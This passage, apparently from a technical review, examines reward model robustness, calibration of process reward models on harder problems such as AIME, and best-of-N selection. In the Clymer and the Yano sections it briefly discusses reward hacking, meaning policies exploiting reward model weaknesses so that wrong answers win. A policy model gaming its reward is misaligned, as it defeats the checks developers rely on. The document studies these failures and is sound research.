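They also tried to detect unfamiliar inputs from the scores $r_A$ and $r_B$ alone, using $-\log(e^{r_A} + e^{r_B})$, which is higher when both scores are low. Its AUROC for separating translated inputs from English ones was 0.73 when the summaries were translated, 0.63 when the texts were, and 0.77 when both were. This is too weak to rely on, and the method depends on the absolute level of the scores, which is arbitrary.

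Stronger reward models were also fragile. In *reWordBench*, Wu, Yasunaga and colleagues (2025) altered RewardBench pairs in 28 ways that should not change which response is better, such as adding typos, paraphrasing or putting quotation marks around both responses. They tested ten of the benchmark's top models, and accuracy dropped throughout, in some cases to below 50%. In RewardBench's mathematics pairs, the correct response always puts its final answer in a box and the wrong one always puts it under a heading. Swapping the two formats lowered accuracy from above 95% to 73% in one case, so some of the apparent skill at judging mathematics came from recognising the format.

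Wu and colleagues also trained their own reward model. Altering the pairs lowered its accuracy about equally on easy and hard ones, by 15.3 points on RewardBench's Chat section and 16.6 on Chat Hard. However, its accuracy on the altered Chat Hard pairs was only 54.1%, which left little room for a larger drop, since guessing would give 50%. Training the model to give paraphrases similar scores reduced the drop on Chat Hard to 8.7 points. More than half of this reduction came from lower accuracy on the unaltered pairs, which fell from 70.6% to 66.4%, and the rest came from accuracy on the altered pairs rising to 57.7%.

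### Scoring hard problems after training on easy ones

In *Easy-to-Hard Generalization*, Sun, Yu and colleagues (2024) trained policies and reward models only on easy MATH problems (levels 1 to 3) and tested them on hard ones (levels 4 and 5). They wanted to imitate a future in which people can check solutions to some problems but not to the hardest ones. The models were versions of Llemma, an open language model for mathematics, with 7 or 34 billion parameters. Some reward models learned from labelled steps, some from final answers and some from both.

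The researchers judged the reward models by how much they improved the choice among many sampled solutions. Majority voting picks the most common final answer, while weighted voting counts each solution's vote in proportion to its reward score. Weighted voting beat majority voting, and by a larger margin on hard problems. A 7-billion-parameter reward model could even improve the choice among solutions generated by the 34-billion-parameter policy. With 1,024 samples per problem, the larger policy reached 52.5% on MATH-500.

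Sun and colleagues conclude that evaluators generalise from easy to hard problems better than generators do, but their evidence for this is weaker than it appears. Majority voting fails when wrong answers outnumber right ones, so a scorer that was equally accurate at every level could still improve more on majority voting when problems are hard. The reranking curves include only reward models trained on easy problems, so they show that such models help, but not how much they lose by never seeing hard problems. The generators also transferred well. A 7-billion-parameter policy trained on easy solutions solved 12.2% of the hard test problems, compared with 9.9% for one trained on solutions at all levels. With a different set of training solutions, the figures were 14.9% and 13.7%.

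In a second experiment, on programming problems, Sun and colleagues trained a reward model on introductory problems and had it pick one of 16 programs. They also report how often at least one of the 16 passed every test, which is the most any selection method could achieve. The last column divides the reward model's success rate by this maximum.

| Code Llama, 34 billion parameters | At least one of 16 passes | Chosen program passes | Share of the possible |
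| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Introductory | 44.0% | 30.0% | 68% |
| Interview | 18.3% | 10.7% | 58% |
| Competition | 8.0% | 3.0% | 38% |

The share falls with difficulty, but the last row is based on only eight problems, because just eight of the 100 competition problems had a passing program. For the 7-billion-parameter version, the shares were 49%, 54% and 50%, with no decline. Even a scorer with constant accuracy would normally show some decline, because when the policy solves a hard problem at all, usually fewer of its 16 programs pass.

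### Training policies on problems the reward model never saw

The same researchers then used an easy-trained PRM as the reward for training 7-billion-parameter policies. The reward combined the PRM's scores with an answer key on easy problems and used the PRM's scores alone on hard ones. They trained the policies with proximal policy optimization (PPO), a standard reinforcement learning algorithm, and with repeated rounds of DPO. The table shows accuracy for policies that started from solutions in the MetaMath collection.

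| Training | Problems used | Reward | Easy | Hard | All |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | – | – | 44.1% | 14.9% | 28.8% |
| PPO | Easy | Answer key | 50.8% | 15.3% | 32.2% |
| PPO | Easy and hard | Answer key for all | 50.8% | 13.4% | 31.2% |
| PPO | Easy and hard | PRM, plus key on easy | 53.8% | 16.0% | 34.0% |
| DPO | Easy | PRM, plus key | 53.8% | 16.0% | 34.0% |
| DPO | Easy and hard | PRM, plus key on easy | 49.6% | 10.7% | 29.2% |

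The paper's main result is a score of 34.0%, compared with the previous best of 33.0%, which another team achieved with training data from every level. The difference amounts to five of the 500 test problems. The earlier system may also have differed in ways other than its training data.

The evidence is even weaker for hard problems. The test set has 262 of them, so the rise from 14.9% to 16.0% means 42 solved instead of 39. A success rate near 15% on that many problems has a sampling error of about two percentage points. The best policies solved 26 more problems overall than the untrained one, and 23 of those were easy. The easy-trained PRM did no visible damage on hard problems under PPO, but these numbers do not establish that it improved the policy's ability to solve them.

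Policies that started from the PRM800K solutions, which were weaker, gained somewhat more. PPO with the PRM raised their accuracy on hard problems from 12.2% to 14.9%, a gain of seven problems, while PPO with an answer key for problems at every level lowered it to 10.7%. One reason may be that a PRM can still reward the better steps when every attempt fails.

The DPO results suggest the opposite. DPO trained only on easy problems did as well as the best PPO run, so it did not need any reward on hard problems to reach that accuracy. Adding hard problems scored by the PRM lowered accuracy on hard test problems to 10.7%, below the policy's starting accuracy. The policy may have learned from the PRM's errors on hard problems. But DPO with answer keys at every level also fell below the starting accuracy, to 12.2%, so the PRM's errors are not the only possible cause. Identifying the cause would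 also require the PRM's scores during training.

Sun and colleagues also chose when to stop each run by measuring accuracy on 500 validation problems from all five levels. This is normal practice, but it requires correct answers to hard problems, which the hypothetical future developer would not have. It would also tend to hide overoptimization by selecting a policy from before accuracy declines.

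### Harder code, harder puzzles

Clymer, Baker and colleagues (2023), in *Generalization Analogies*, tested reward models on 69 shifts between training and test data. Six of these went from easy to hard tasks, covering general instructions, school science, mathematics, code, logic puzzles and Raven's matrices, which involve completing a visual pattern. They defined a task as harder if fewer English speakers could evaluate it. After training on easy matrices, a reward model built on LLaMA-30B chose correctly on 75% of much harder ones, compared with 50% for guessing.

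An accuracy figure like this does not show how much the reward training contributed, because the underlying language model may already favour good responses. The researchers therefore compared each reward model with a simple rule that involves no such training. The rule picks the response whose words the original language model finds more probable on average. If $S$ is the reward model's accuracy on the new task, $Z$ the rule's accuracy and $T$ the accuracy after training on the new task itself, the benefit is

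$$\text{differential elicitation} = \frac{S - Z}{T}$$

For general instructions, training on easy examples gave a benefit of 0.18 on hard ones. For code, the benefit was −0.06, so the trained reward model did slightly worse than the rule. If $T$ is close to 1, the reward model was about 72% accurate on hard code and the rule about 78%. Guessing would have scored −0.28, so the reward model was well above chance, but training on easy code had not helped it. These two shifts come from a set of 15 that the researchers selected partly because reward models did badly on them, so results on the other four easy-to-hard shifts may be better.

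Clymer and colleagues measured calibration with a variant of ECE that squares the gaps between confidence and accuracy before averaging them. Standard fine-tuning had an error of 0.37. Methods that read an answer from the model's internal activations did better, at about 0.3, although the logistic curve that converted their outputs to probabilities was fitted only to the original task. Random guessing had the lowest error, 0.01. These figures are averages over the 15 selected shifts, only two of which concern difficulty. They show that confidence can be badly wrong on unfamiliar tasks, but not whether it gets worse on harder ones.

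Reward models may also be accurate on hard tasks for shallow reasons. Across all the shifts, the LLaMA-30B reward models chose the same response as the probability rule in 70% of test pairs and the correct response in 66%. The researchers found only weak support for the idea that the reward models had simply learned to prefer predictable text. They think it more likely that training picks up features common in ordinary text, such as a helpful tone. The reward models often failed tests designed to separate such features from following instructions. For example, when a prompt offered $100 for disobeying the instruction, they often preferred the disobedient response.

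This matters more for reinforcement learning than for sorting ordinary responses. Clymer and colleagues point out that a reward model used to train a policy must generalise well in the worst case, because the policy may learn to exploit its weaknesses. Encouragingly, for most of the shifts they tried, the outcome changed completely when six of the 650 training examples came from the new task. Even a few reliable labels on hard problems might therefore be worth collecting, though the cases they describe did not involve difficulty.

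### Why easy examples can be enough

One explanation for the successes is that training on easy examples draws out knowledge the language model already has. Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2024), in *The Unreasonable Effectiveness of Easy Training Data for Hard Tasks*, tested this idea on models that answer questions. They compared accuracy on hard questions after training on easy examples, after training on hard ones and with no examples, and defined

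$$\text{supervision gap recovered} = \frac{\text{easy} - \text{none}}{\text{hard} - \text{none}}$$

If a model scores 50% with no examples, 60% after hard examples and 58% after easy ones, easy examples recover 80% of the gain from hard ones. For Llama-2-70B, with at most ten examples in the prompt, the recovered share was between 72% and 100% across six measures of difficulty. Some of these estimates are very imprecise. The 95% interval was 97% ± 59 percentage points for college science questions after high-school examples, and 72% ± 93 points for trivia questions that combine several facts. Only the school science results have reasonably narrow intervals, and not for every measure.

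Recovery declined as the gap in difficulty grew. On college science questions, examples from eighth grade recovered 74% and examples from third grade 57%. Even the third-grade examples helped, although ten of them can hardly have taught the model any college physics. Hase and colleagues could not rule out that the model had seen some test questions in pretraining.

Their work did not involve reward models, but one of their methods works much like one. It adds a linear layer to a frozen language model, scores each possible answer and picks the highest. With this method, training on easy data gave better results on hard college questions than training on hard data when 10% of the easy labels and 20% of the hard ones were wrong. Developers who collect human judgements face the same trade-off, since people make more mistakes on hard prompts.

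Kordi, Nayak and colleagues (2025) reported less favourable results in a larger, later study, *Revisiting Generalization Across Difficulty Levels*. They estimated the difficulty of questions in six datasets from the recorded answers of thousands of language models. For this they used the same logistic curve as the Bradley–Terry model, counting each correct answer as a language model's win over the question. They then divided each dataset into ten levels of difficulty, trained models on one level and tested them on the others. Transfer weakened as the distance between levels grew, and training sometimes made a model worse.

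The starting models may explain part of the disagreement. Hase and colleagues used a base model that had not learned to follow instructions. On GSM8K, eight worked examples raised its accuracy from 4.8% to 56.2%, and much of that gain probably came from learning how to set out an answer, which easy examples can teach as well as hard ones. On two other datasets, however, they found that matching the format with trivial examples did not account for the results. Kordi and colleagues started from models that already followed instructions, so training had less room to improve them and could more easily make them worse.

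Kordi and colleagues also found that human measures of difficulty, such as school grade, mostly correlate weakly with difficulty for language models. A jump that looks large to a teacher may therefore be small for a model, which would make the earlier results look stronger than they are. This is less of a concern for Sun and colleagues' results, because their policy solved 44% of easy problems and 15% of hard ones before reinforcement learning, so the MATH levels did track difficulty for the model. But levels 4 and 5 are only moderately harder than level 3, and the experiment provides no evidence about a jump from school exercises to research problems. Kordi and colleagues trained models to answer questions, so their results are not direct evidence about Sun and colleagues' findings on reward models.

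Evaluating may also require less of a model than solving. *Why is Your Language Model a Poor Implicit Reward Model?* (2025) proves this for reward models that derive their scores from a language model's own probabilities. Such a model can score every correct response clearly above every wrong one even if training has raised its chance of writing a correct response by no more than a constant factor, so a chance that began at one in a million can stay tiny. A model can therefore, in principle, judge problems it cannot solve, but the theorem does not show that training on easy problems will produce such a model.

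Mathematics also has the advantage that a hard solution can consist largely of easy steps. Someone who can check the algebra in a level 2 problem can check most of the algebra in a level 5 problem. Sun and colleagues found that a reward model trained only on final answers agreed more with a PRM than with the answer key, which suggests that it had learned to recognise sound steps. Transfer from easy to hard problems should fail when the difficulty is in noticing what a solution leaves out, such as the missed cases that Zhou and colleagues found in strong policies' solutions.

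The tests of easy-trained reward models on mathematics and code depended mainly on relative scores. Doubling the score of every solution to a problem does not change the winner of a weighted vote. PPO subtracts a learned estimate of the expected reward, so a uniform overestimate on hard problems largely cancels out. A reward model could therefore do well in all of Sun's experiments and still be badly overconfident, as Park and colleagues' PRMs were on AIME problems.

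## How far reward scores overstate success on harder problems

Park and colleagues measured overconfidence by comparing the scores of process reward models (PRMs) with an estimate of the policy's chance of success. Each policy generated eight solutions to each problem. The researchers truncated each solution after every step and had the same policy finish it eight times. The share of correct endings estimates the partial solution's chance of success. If three of the eight endings are correct, the estimate is 0.375, and a PRM score of 0.8 is too high by 0.425.

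Eight endings are too few to estimate precisely how likely any single partial solution is to succeed. If the true chance is 10%, all eight endings will be wrong 43% of the time. These sampling errors largely cancel out in the ECE, which averages over many partial solutions, and they add at most 0.03 to the Brier score. The Brier score here compares each PRM score with a success rate instead of a single right-or-wrong outcome, so a perfect scorer would get close to zero.

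The six policies were two Llama models, two Qwen2.5-Math models and two R1-Distill models, which were trained on outputs from the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1. The researchers tested three PRMs and focused on Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B, the most accurate small open PRM on a benchmark of step-by-step checking.

### From MATH to AIME

The table gives results for Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B on MATH-500 and on 60 problems from the 2024 and 2025 AIME competitions, ordered by the policies' pass rates on MATH-500.

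| Policy | Pass rate, MATH-500 | ECE, MATH-500 | Brier, MATH-500 | Pass rate, AIME | ECE, AIME | Brier, AIME |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Llama-3.2-1B | 22.6% | 0.28 | 0.24 | 0.4% | 0.24 | 0.19 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 46.6% | 0.24 | 0.20 | 2.7% | 0.28 | 0.23 |
| R1-Distill-Llama-8B | 67.3% | 0.13 | 0.16 | 7.8% | 0.48 | 0.38 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | 69.7% | 0.16 | 0.15 | 9.3% | 0.40 | 0.33 |
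| R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 75.6% | 0.11 | 0.15 | 14.1% | 0.51 | 0.41 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 79.9% | 0.10 | 0.10 | 8.9% | 0.35 | 0.29 |

For five of the six policies, both measures are worse on AIME than on MATH-500, and for R1-Distill-Qwen-7B the ECE is more than four times as high. Almost all of the AIME error is overestimation. Park and colleagues computed a Brier score that counts only reward scores above the true success rate. It accounts for at least 96% of the full Brier score on AIME, compared with 71% to 92% on MATH-500.

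Llama-3.2-1B is the exception, with a slightly lower ECE on AIME than on MATH-500. If the PRM overestimates in every bin, its average score for this policy fell from roughly 0.50 on MATH-500 to 0.24 on AIME. The policy's pass rate fell proportionally much further, from 23% to 0.4%, so the average score went from about twice the true rate to more than 50 times it, although the absolute gap shrank.

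Park and colleagues conclude that PRMs overestimate weaker policies more. The MATH-500 results support this, with an ECE of 0.28 for the weakest policy and 0.10 for the strongest. The AIME results contradict it, because the two Llama models have the lowest ECE and the two R1-Distill models have the highest. This is probably because every policy fails on most AIME problems, so the size of the error depends mainly on how convincing the failed solutions look. Zhou and colleagues found that weak models make more visible mistakes, and a PRM that detects them will give low scores. A weak policy is therefore most likely to receive inflated scores on problems that stronger policies can solve.

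### What overconfidence costs in samples

Overconfidence becomes expensive when the score determines how many solutions to draw. Suppose each solution is correct with probability $p$, independently of the others. The chance that $N$ solutions are all wrong is $(1-p)^N$. To get at least one correct solution with probability $C$, one therefore needs

$$N = \frac{\log(1-C)}{\log(1-p)}$$

solutions, rounded up. If a PRM gives a success rate of 0.5 and the target is 90%, the formula calls for four. The table shows what happens if the true rate is lower.

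| True success rate | Samples needed for 90% | Chance that four samples include a correct one |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0.5 | 4 | 94% |
| 0.3 | 7 | 76% |
| 0.1 | 22 | 34% |
| 0.01 | 230 | 4% |

An overestimate of the same size reduces the chance of success more on hard problems. If a PRM predicts a success rate of 0.9 when the true rate is 0.8, the formula gives one sample instead of two, and the chance of success is 80% instead of the intended 90%. If it predicts 0.12 when the true rate is 0.02, the formula gives 19 samples instead of 114, and the chance of success drops to 32%. Both errors are 0.10 and count equally towards the ECE. Developers who use scores to set sampling budgets should therefore check the ratio of predicted to true success rates when the true rate is low.

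A score that is right on average can also lead to too few samples. Suppose half the problems have a success rate of 0.19 and the other half 0.01, and the PRM gives all of them a score of 0.10. Its ECE is zero. The formula gives 22 samples per problem, which almost always produce a correct solution to the easier problems but only 20% of the time to the harder ones. The overall success rate is 59%, not 90%.

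Park and colleagues tested this way of setting budgets with a target of 99% and a limit of 64 samples per problem. The PRM scored the bare problem, before the policy had written any steps. With uncorrected scores from Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B, the average budget was 1.04 samples on MATH-500 and 1.25 on AIME. The formula calls for a single sample only when the score is at least 0.99, so the PRM must have scored at least three-quarters of the AIME problems that high. The best policy's pass rate on the AIME problems was 14%. The scores may be so high partly because a bare problem is an unusual input for a PRM, with no steps to find fault with. The other two PRMs were less extreme, with average budgets of about five samples on MATH-500 and eight to ten on AIME.

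Scoring only the problem also gives all six policies the same score on each problem, although their pass rates on MATH-500 range from 23% to 80%.

When uncorrected PRM scores were used to set the sampling budgets, Llama-3.2-1B's accuracy on MATH-500 was 22.8%, about the same as with a single sample. Its accuracy was 47.6% when it always drew 64 samples and kept the one the PRM scored highest. With corrected scores, the budgets averaged 41 samples and accuracy reached 46.2%.

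### Why one curve cannot correct every score

Temperature scaling is the simplest common way to reduce overconfidence. A PRM of this type computes one number for "good" and one for "bad", and the difference between them, $d$, determines the score. Temperature scaling divides this difference by a constant $T$:

$$\text{corrected score} = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-d/T}}$$

A temperature $T$ above 1 pulls every score towards 0.5. With $T = 4$, a score of 0.9 becomes 0.63. But even a very large $T$ cannot move a score from above 0.5 to below it. If a partial solution scores 0.9 and its true chance of success is 0.1, temperature scaling leaves an error of at least 0.4. This limit matters little when most scores are only somewhat too high, but it matters on AIME, where nearly all true success rates are low.

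Park and colleagues also tried two more flexible methods. Histogram binning replaces each score with the success rate of calibration examples in the same score range. Isotonic regression fits a curve that never falls but can otherwise take any shape. Both can turn 0.9 into 0.1, but they give all solutions with the same score the same corrected score. If solutions with a score of 0.9 succeed 70% of the time on MATH, a curve fitted on MATH will return 0.7 for an AIME solution with the same score, whatever its real chance of success. In the experiments, the simple methods often helped with Llama-3.2-1B, whose scores were too high nearly everywhere, but typically did poorly on AIME.

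### Predicting a cautious success rate

Park and colleagues propose correcting the scores by retraining part of the PRM so that it can use the content of the solution as well as the original score. They used 500 problems from the MATH training set to measure how often the policy they wanted to correct for succeeded from partial solutions. They then replaced the PRM's output layer with one that returns three values, all initially equal to the original score, and adjusted a small set of weights inside the model.

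The new outputs estimate quantiles of the success rate. A 10% quantile is a cautious estimate, which the true success rate should exceed in about nine out of ten similar cases. The 50% quantile is the median. Training uses a loss that treats overestimates and underestimates differently. For a quantile level $\beta$, a predicted success rate $r$ and a measured success rate $p$, it is

$$\text{loss} = \beta \max(0,\, p - r) + (1-\beta)\max(0,\, r - p)$$

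With $\beta = 0.1$ and a measured rate of 0.3, the loss is 0.18 for a prediction of 0.5 and 0.02 for a prediction of 0.1. An overestimate incurs nine times the loss of an underestimate of the same size, so the prediction falls until the true rate is below it in only about a tenth of cases. With $\beta = 0.5$, the two errors incur equal loss, and the prediction settles at the median.

The cautious estimate addresses the budget problem described above, in which one score covers problems with very different success rates. For a target of 99% and the 10% quantile, Park and colleagues derive a guaranteed success rate of up to about 0.99 × 0.9, or 89%. The guarantee requires unlimited samples, a perfect way to recognise the correct solution, and new problems from the same source as the calibration problems. Calibrating on MATH and testing on AIME breaks the last condition, so the success rate on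 AIME has to be measured.

With the median prediction, the ECE across the six policies fell from 0.24–0.51 to 0.004–0.10 on AIME and from 0.10–0.28 to 0.09–0.15 on MATH-500. The corrected scores had a lower ECE on AIME than on MATH-500 for five of the six policies.

A low ECE on AIME does not mean that the corrected PRM is better at judging solutions. When almost every attempt fails, a scorer can reach a very low ECE by returning values near zero for everything. The sampling budgets suggest that the corrected PRM did something similar. With a 99% target, any cautious estimate below about 7% leads to the full 64 samples, and the budgets on AIME averaged between 91% and 100% of that limit. The PRM therefore recognized the problems as hard but barely distinguished between them.

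A second calibration measure, which gives every occupied score range equal weight however few predictions it contains, also captures errors that the ECE mostly hides. For Llama-3.1-8B on AIME, this measure was still 0.40 after correction, while the ECE was 0.08. The corrected scores were often far off in ranges that contained few partial solutions. Those ranges probably include the high scores, in which case the errors affect the solutions a developer would most want to trust.

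Good calibration also did not make a PRM good at choosing solutions. ReasonEval-7B was fairly well calibrated before correction, but using it to choose among 64 solutions often gave lower accuracy than picking one at random. Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B was much worse calibrated at first but ranked solutions well. After correction, it was better calibrated than ReasonEval-7B.

### A less favourable second measurement

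*Distributional Process Reward Models* (Ma, Hadfield-Menell and Greenewald, 2026) measured the same PRM on the data that Park and colleagues had released. Greenewald worked on both studies. The newer study confirms that calibration is much worse on AIME, and this time the ECE rose for all six policies, including Llama-3.2-1B. The two R1-Distill models again had the highest ECE on AIME. But the uncorrected errors on AIME were between 0.56 and 0.77, considerably larger than in the original study. They should have been similar because the PRM and the data were the same, so the true size of the overestimate is uncertain.

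The corrections also worked less well. Ma and colleagues used a simpler form of quantile regression that trains only a new output layer for the PRM. It lowered the ECE on AIME to between 0.42 and 0.55. Their own method, based on optimal transport, lowered it to 0.09 for Llama-3.2-1B and to between 0.30 and 0.42 for the other five policies.

The method learns a single function that takes a quantile level and returns a success rate that never falls as the level rises. Quantile regression lacks this constraint, so it can return a 10% quantile higher than the median, which contradicts the definition of a quantile. The learned function also lets a developer compute any quantile after training, not only those chosen beforehand.

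These results show that a correction fitted on MATH can leave large errors on AIME. Ma and colleagues list sensitivity to a shift between calibration and test problems as a limitation. The details of the method also matter a great deal. Adjusting weights inside the PRM gives it more room to improve than changing its output layer does, so these results are not a failed replication of the original correction.

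### Separating the PRM's error from the change of policy

A correction fitted with completions from the policy in use can reduce both the process reward model's own errors and the mismatch between policies. Qiao and colleagues separated the two for visual mathematics problems in an October 2026 study, which also offers some evidence of how much each contributes.

They trained PRMs on success rates from an older family of models, InternVL2.5, and tested them on partial solutions by a newer model, InternVL3-8B. For each test set, they estimated the true success rate of each of 1,000 partial solutions from 16 completions. The table shows the ECE before and after several corrections. The version of MathVerse used here puts the whole problem in the image, and MMStar tests general questions about images.

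| Test set | Policy's accuracy | Uncorrected | Temperature scaling | Quantile regression | Ensemble, older models' labels | Ensemble, new policy's labels |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| MathVision | 30% | 0.32 | 0.34 | 0.21 | 0.21 | 0.16 |
| MathVerse | 45% | 0.29 | 0.31 | 0.21 | 0.20 | 0.16 |
| MathVista | 66% | 0.15 | 0.25 | 0.14 | 0.11 | 0.05 |
| MMStar | 66% | 0.27 | 0.27 | 0.18 | 0.22 | 0.13 |

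On the three mathematics sets, the uncorrected expected calibration error (ECE) rises as the policy's accuracy falls. But the policy is as accurate on MMStar as on MathVista, and the ECE is almost twice as high on MMStar, so low accuracy cannot be the only cause of poor calibration.

Temperature scaling did not improve calibration on any mathematics set and clearly worsened it on MathVista. The comparison is slightly uneven because the uncorrected PRM was trained on all the data, while the corrected one was trained on 80% of it, with the rest reserved for calibration. But quantile regression had the same disadvantage and still lowered the ECE on the two hardest sets by about a quarter to a third.

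The ensemble Qiao and colleagues propose has 20 output layers that each score the same partial solution, and a small network that learns how to weight their scores. This weighting is meant to reduce the PRM's own errors. The method then shifts weight towards the lower scores to counter overestimation of a weaker policy. If two output layers with equal weight return 0.9 and 0.7, the setting used in the experiments puts 98% of the weight on 0.7.

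This second step uses no information about the policy. The result is a weighted average of the 20 scores, so it can never be lower than the lowest of them. If all 20 output layers return about 0.9 because they learned from a strong model's success rates, the final score will also be about 0.9, even if the policy in use succeeds only 10% of the time. The method can correct overestimates when its output layers disagree, but it needs new labels to correct overestimates they all share.

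The last two columns of the table, which compare two sources of labels for the network that assigns the weights in the same method, support this reading. Using completions from InternVL3-8B itself instead of the older models lowered the ECE on every set, by about half on MathVista and about a quarter on MathVision. The remaining error on MathVision, 0.16, is three times as large as on MathVista. A change of policy therefore seems to explain only part of the overconfidence on the harder set. Much of the rest is probably due to the PRM's own mistakes on unfamiliar problems.

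### Calibration of pairwise reward models

These results all concern PRMs. A pairwise reward model's confidence is about which of two responses is better, and Peng, Qi and colleagues (2026) report very good calibration in this sense in *WildReward*. They trained reward models on 186,000 responses from real conversations between users and chatbots. A language model sorted the user's reply to each response into one of several levels, from outright rejection to explicit satisfaction. The reward model learned to predict this level, so its score is meaningful for a single response, not only relative to other responses to the same prompt.

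To test calibration, they took the score difference between the two responses in each RM-Bench pair at the Normal level, where both responses have the same style. They used Platt scaling on half the pairs to fit a curve that turns score differences into probabilities of being right. On the other half, the expected calibration error (ECE) was 2.8%. ArmoRM, an older reward model, had an ECE of 8.8%.

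This result shows that a simple curve can describe how WildReward's accuracy depends on the score difference. It does not show that the raw scores were calibrated, because the curve was fitted to the model's accuracy on the same kind of pairs. Even a reward model with uninformative score differences could pass this test, because the fitted curve would return the model's overall accuracy for every pair.

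Larger differences between WildReward's scores do indicate that its choice is more likely to be correct. When Peng and colleagues kept only pairs with a difference above 0.2, about half remained, and accuracy on them was 87%. The two WildReward models are right on 77% and 78% of all Normal pairs, so accuracy on the discarded half must have been around 67% to 70%. A developer could send pairs with small score differences to a person or a stronger model.

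They also tested whether the scores are comparable across prompts, using 948 separate conversations. WildReward separated well-received responses from badly received ones better than several Bradley–Terry models did. This would be expected of a model that learned absolute levels, but the test favours WildReward because the test labels came from nearly the same process as the model's training data.

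The calibration result for Normal pairs may not hold on harder ones. The larger WildReward model's accuracy falls from 78% on Normal pairs to 70% on Hard pairs, in which the worse response has the richer style. If the score differences stayed about as large, a curve fitted on Normal pairs would overstate accuracy on Hard pairs by more than eight percentage points. If the differences shrank enough, the curve might remain well calibrated. Fitting a new curve to Hard pairs would hide the problem, because it would adjust to the lower accuracy.

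Even a test on Hard pairs would only measure the effect of misleading style. Researchers could measure the effect of prompt difficulty by fitting the curve on pairs of correct and wrong answers to problems with a high pass rate, then applying it unchanged to pairs from problems with a low pass rate. Every pair would contain one correct answer, so any increase in overconfidence would mean that the same score difference predicted less reliably which answer was right.

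## Choosing the best of many samples at each difficulty level

Best-of-N returns the answer with the highest reward score, so the result depends on how well the reward model scores the few highest-scoring answers rather than a typical one. Scoring errors are more common among these answers, because an answer can get a high score either by being good or by being overrated.

Suppose a problem is so hard that all of a policy's answers are wrong, and the reward model gives 5% of wrong answers a score above 0.9. The chance that the highest score exceeds 0.9 is 5% with one answer, 19% with four, 56% with 16 and 96% with 64. The selected answer's score therefore tends to rise as more answers are sampled, even though the answer is always wrong.

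Selection would not inflate the winning score if scores were calibrated separately on every prompt. A winning answer with a score of 0.9 would then be correct 90% of the time, no matter how many independent answers it was chosen from. On the impossible problem, every answer would have to score zero. When scores are calibrated only on a mixture of easy and hard prompts, selection can inflate the winning score.

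### A contest between the highest scores

*Tail Competition Explains Scaling in Best-of-N Sampling for Verifiable Problems* (Yano, Ishibashi and Oyamada, 2026) analyses best-of-N by comparing the highest-scoring correct answer with the highest-scoring wrong one. The theory assumes that each answer is either correct or wrong and that the policy draws answers independently.

With two samples, the reward model's choice matters only if one answer is correct and the other wrong. If the pass rate is $p$ and the reward model prefers the correct answer with probability $A$, the second sample changes accuracy by

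$$p(1-p)(2A-1)$$

The second sample therefore helps whenever pairwise accuracy on the problem is above 50%. If pairwise accuracy is 80%, the accuracy of the selected answer rises by 15 percentage points at a pass rate of 50%, but by only 1.2 points at 2%.

With many samples, the upper tails of the two score distributions decide the contest. If scores follow a normal distribution with mean $\mu$ and standard deviation $\sigma$, the highest of $m$ scores is roughly

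$$\mu + \sigma\sqrt{2\ln m}$$

The second term grows without limit, so the group with the larger spread eventually has the higher top score, even if its average is lower. This gives four possible patterns. The last column of the table shows how often each pattern occurred when Yano and colleagues scored real answers to mathematics and programming problems.

| Higher average score | Larger spread | Accuracy as N grows | Share of cases |
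| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Correct answers | Correct answers | Rises towards 100% | 18% |
| Wrong answers | Correct answers | Falls, then rises towards 100% | 1% |
| Correct answers | Wrong answers | Rises, then falls towards zero | 71% |
| Wrong answers | Wrong answers | Falls towards zero | 10% |

In the most common pattern, the best wrong answer catches up with the best correct one at about

$$N^{*} = \exp\left(\frac{(\mu_c-\mu_w)^2}{2(\sigma_w-\sigma_c)^2}\right)$$

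where $c$ stands for correct answers and $w$ for wrong ones. This estimate leaves out the pass rate, which does affect the outcome. Suppose correct answers have an average score of 2 and a standard deviation of 1, and wrong answers have an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 1.5. The table shows approximate best-of-N accuracy on an easy and a hard problem that share these score distributions.

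| Pass rate | N = 1 | N = 4 | N = 16 | N = 64 | N = 256 | N = 4,096 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 50% | 50% | 80% | 87% | 86% | 83% | 71% |
| 2% | 2% | 5% | 10% | 12% | 11% | 6% |

In this example, a score of 3.6 is the strongest evidence that an answer is correct, multiplying the odds by 7.4. A score of 6 multiplies them by only 1.5, and a score of 7 by about 0.3. Drawing more samples pushes the winning score past 3.6 on both problems, but sooner on the easy one, because half of its answers come from the group with the higher average. Between its peak and N = 4,096, accuracy falls by 16 points on the easy problem and by 6 on the hard one, where 6 points is half of all successes.

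Yano and colleagues call the rise and fall "reward hacking". *Correlated Proxies* uses a stricter definition, which neither problem meets because accuracy at N = 4,096 is still higher than with a single sample.

The formula for $N^{*}$ gives about 3,000 here, but accuracy peaks near 16 on the easy problem and near 64 on the hard one. The formula estimates the N at which the two highest scores become equal, and accuracy may start falling well before that. Yano and colleagues acknowledge that it does not give the best N exactly, but they report that it matched the peak well in their simulations.

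### The theory on real scores

The real answers came from a public dataset with 10,000 answers for each of 2,878 problem and language model pairs. Yano and colleagues scored the answers with six reward models that rank near the top of RewardBench 2.

Scores for wrong answers had the larger spread in about 80% of cases, so the theory predicts that accuracy will eventually fall towards zero in most of them. But overall accuracy was still rising at the largest N tested. It rose from about 33% at N = 32 to 39% at N = 8,192 with Skywork-Reward-V2-Qwen3-8B, and from 31.5% to 34.3% with a reward model from Malik and colleagues. The predicted fall may come only at much larger N. On some problems it may never come, because real scores often do not follow normal distributions. For example, one reward model's scores for wrong answers passed a test of normality on only 23% of MATH problems answered by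 Pythia-12B, an older language model.

For the cases in which accuracy does fall, Yano and colleagues also report that accuracy with Skywork-Reward-V2-Qwen3-8B fell from 16% at N = 256 to 5% at N = 8,192. The drop is steep partly because of how they chose the cases. A sample of 8,192 from a pool of 10,000 also usually includes the pool's highest-scoring answer, so the 5% figure depends heavily on whether that one answer is correct.

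They propose a rule for stopping early without answer labels. It fits two normal curves to the scores seen so far, assumes the one with the higher average represents the correct answers, and stops at the estimated $N^{*}$ if the other curve is wider. In the cases where accuracy falls, the rule raised final accuracy from 5% to 9%, still well below the 16% reached at smaller N, possibly because $N^{*}$ comes too late. Over all problems, it used 28% fewer samples and left accuracy almost unchanged.

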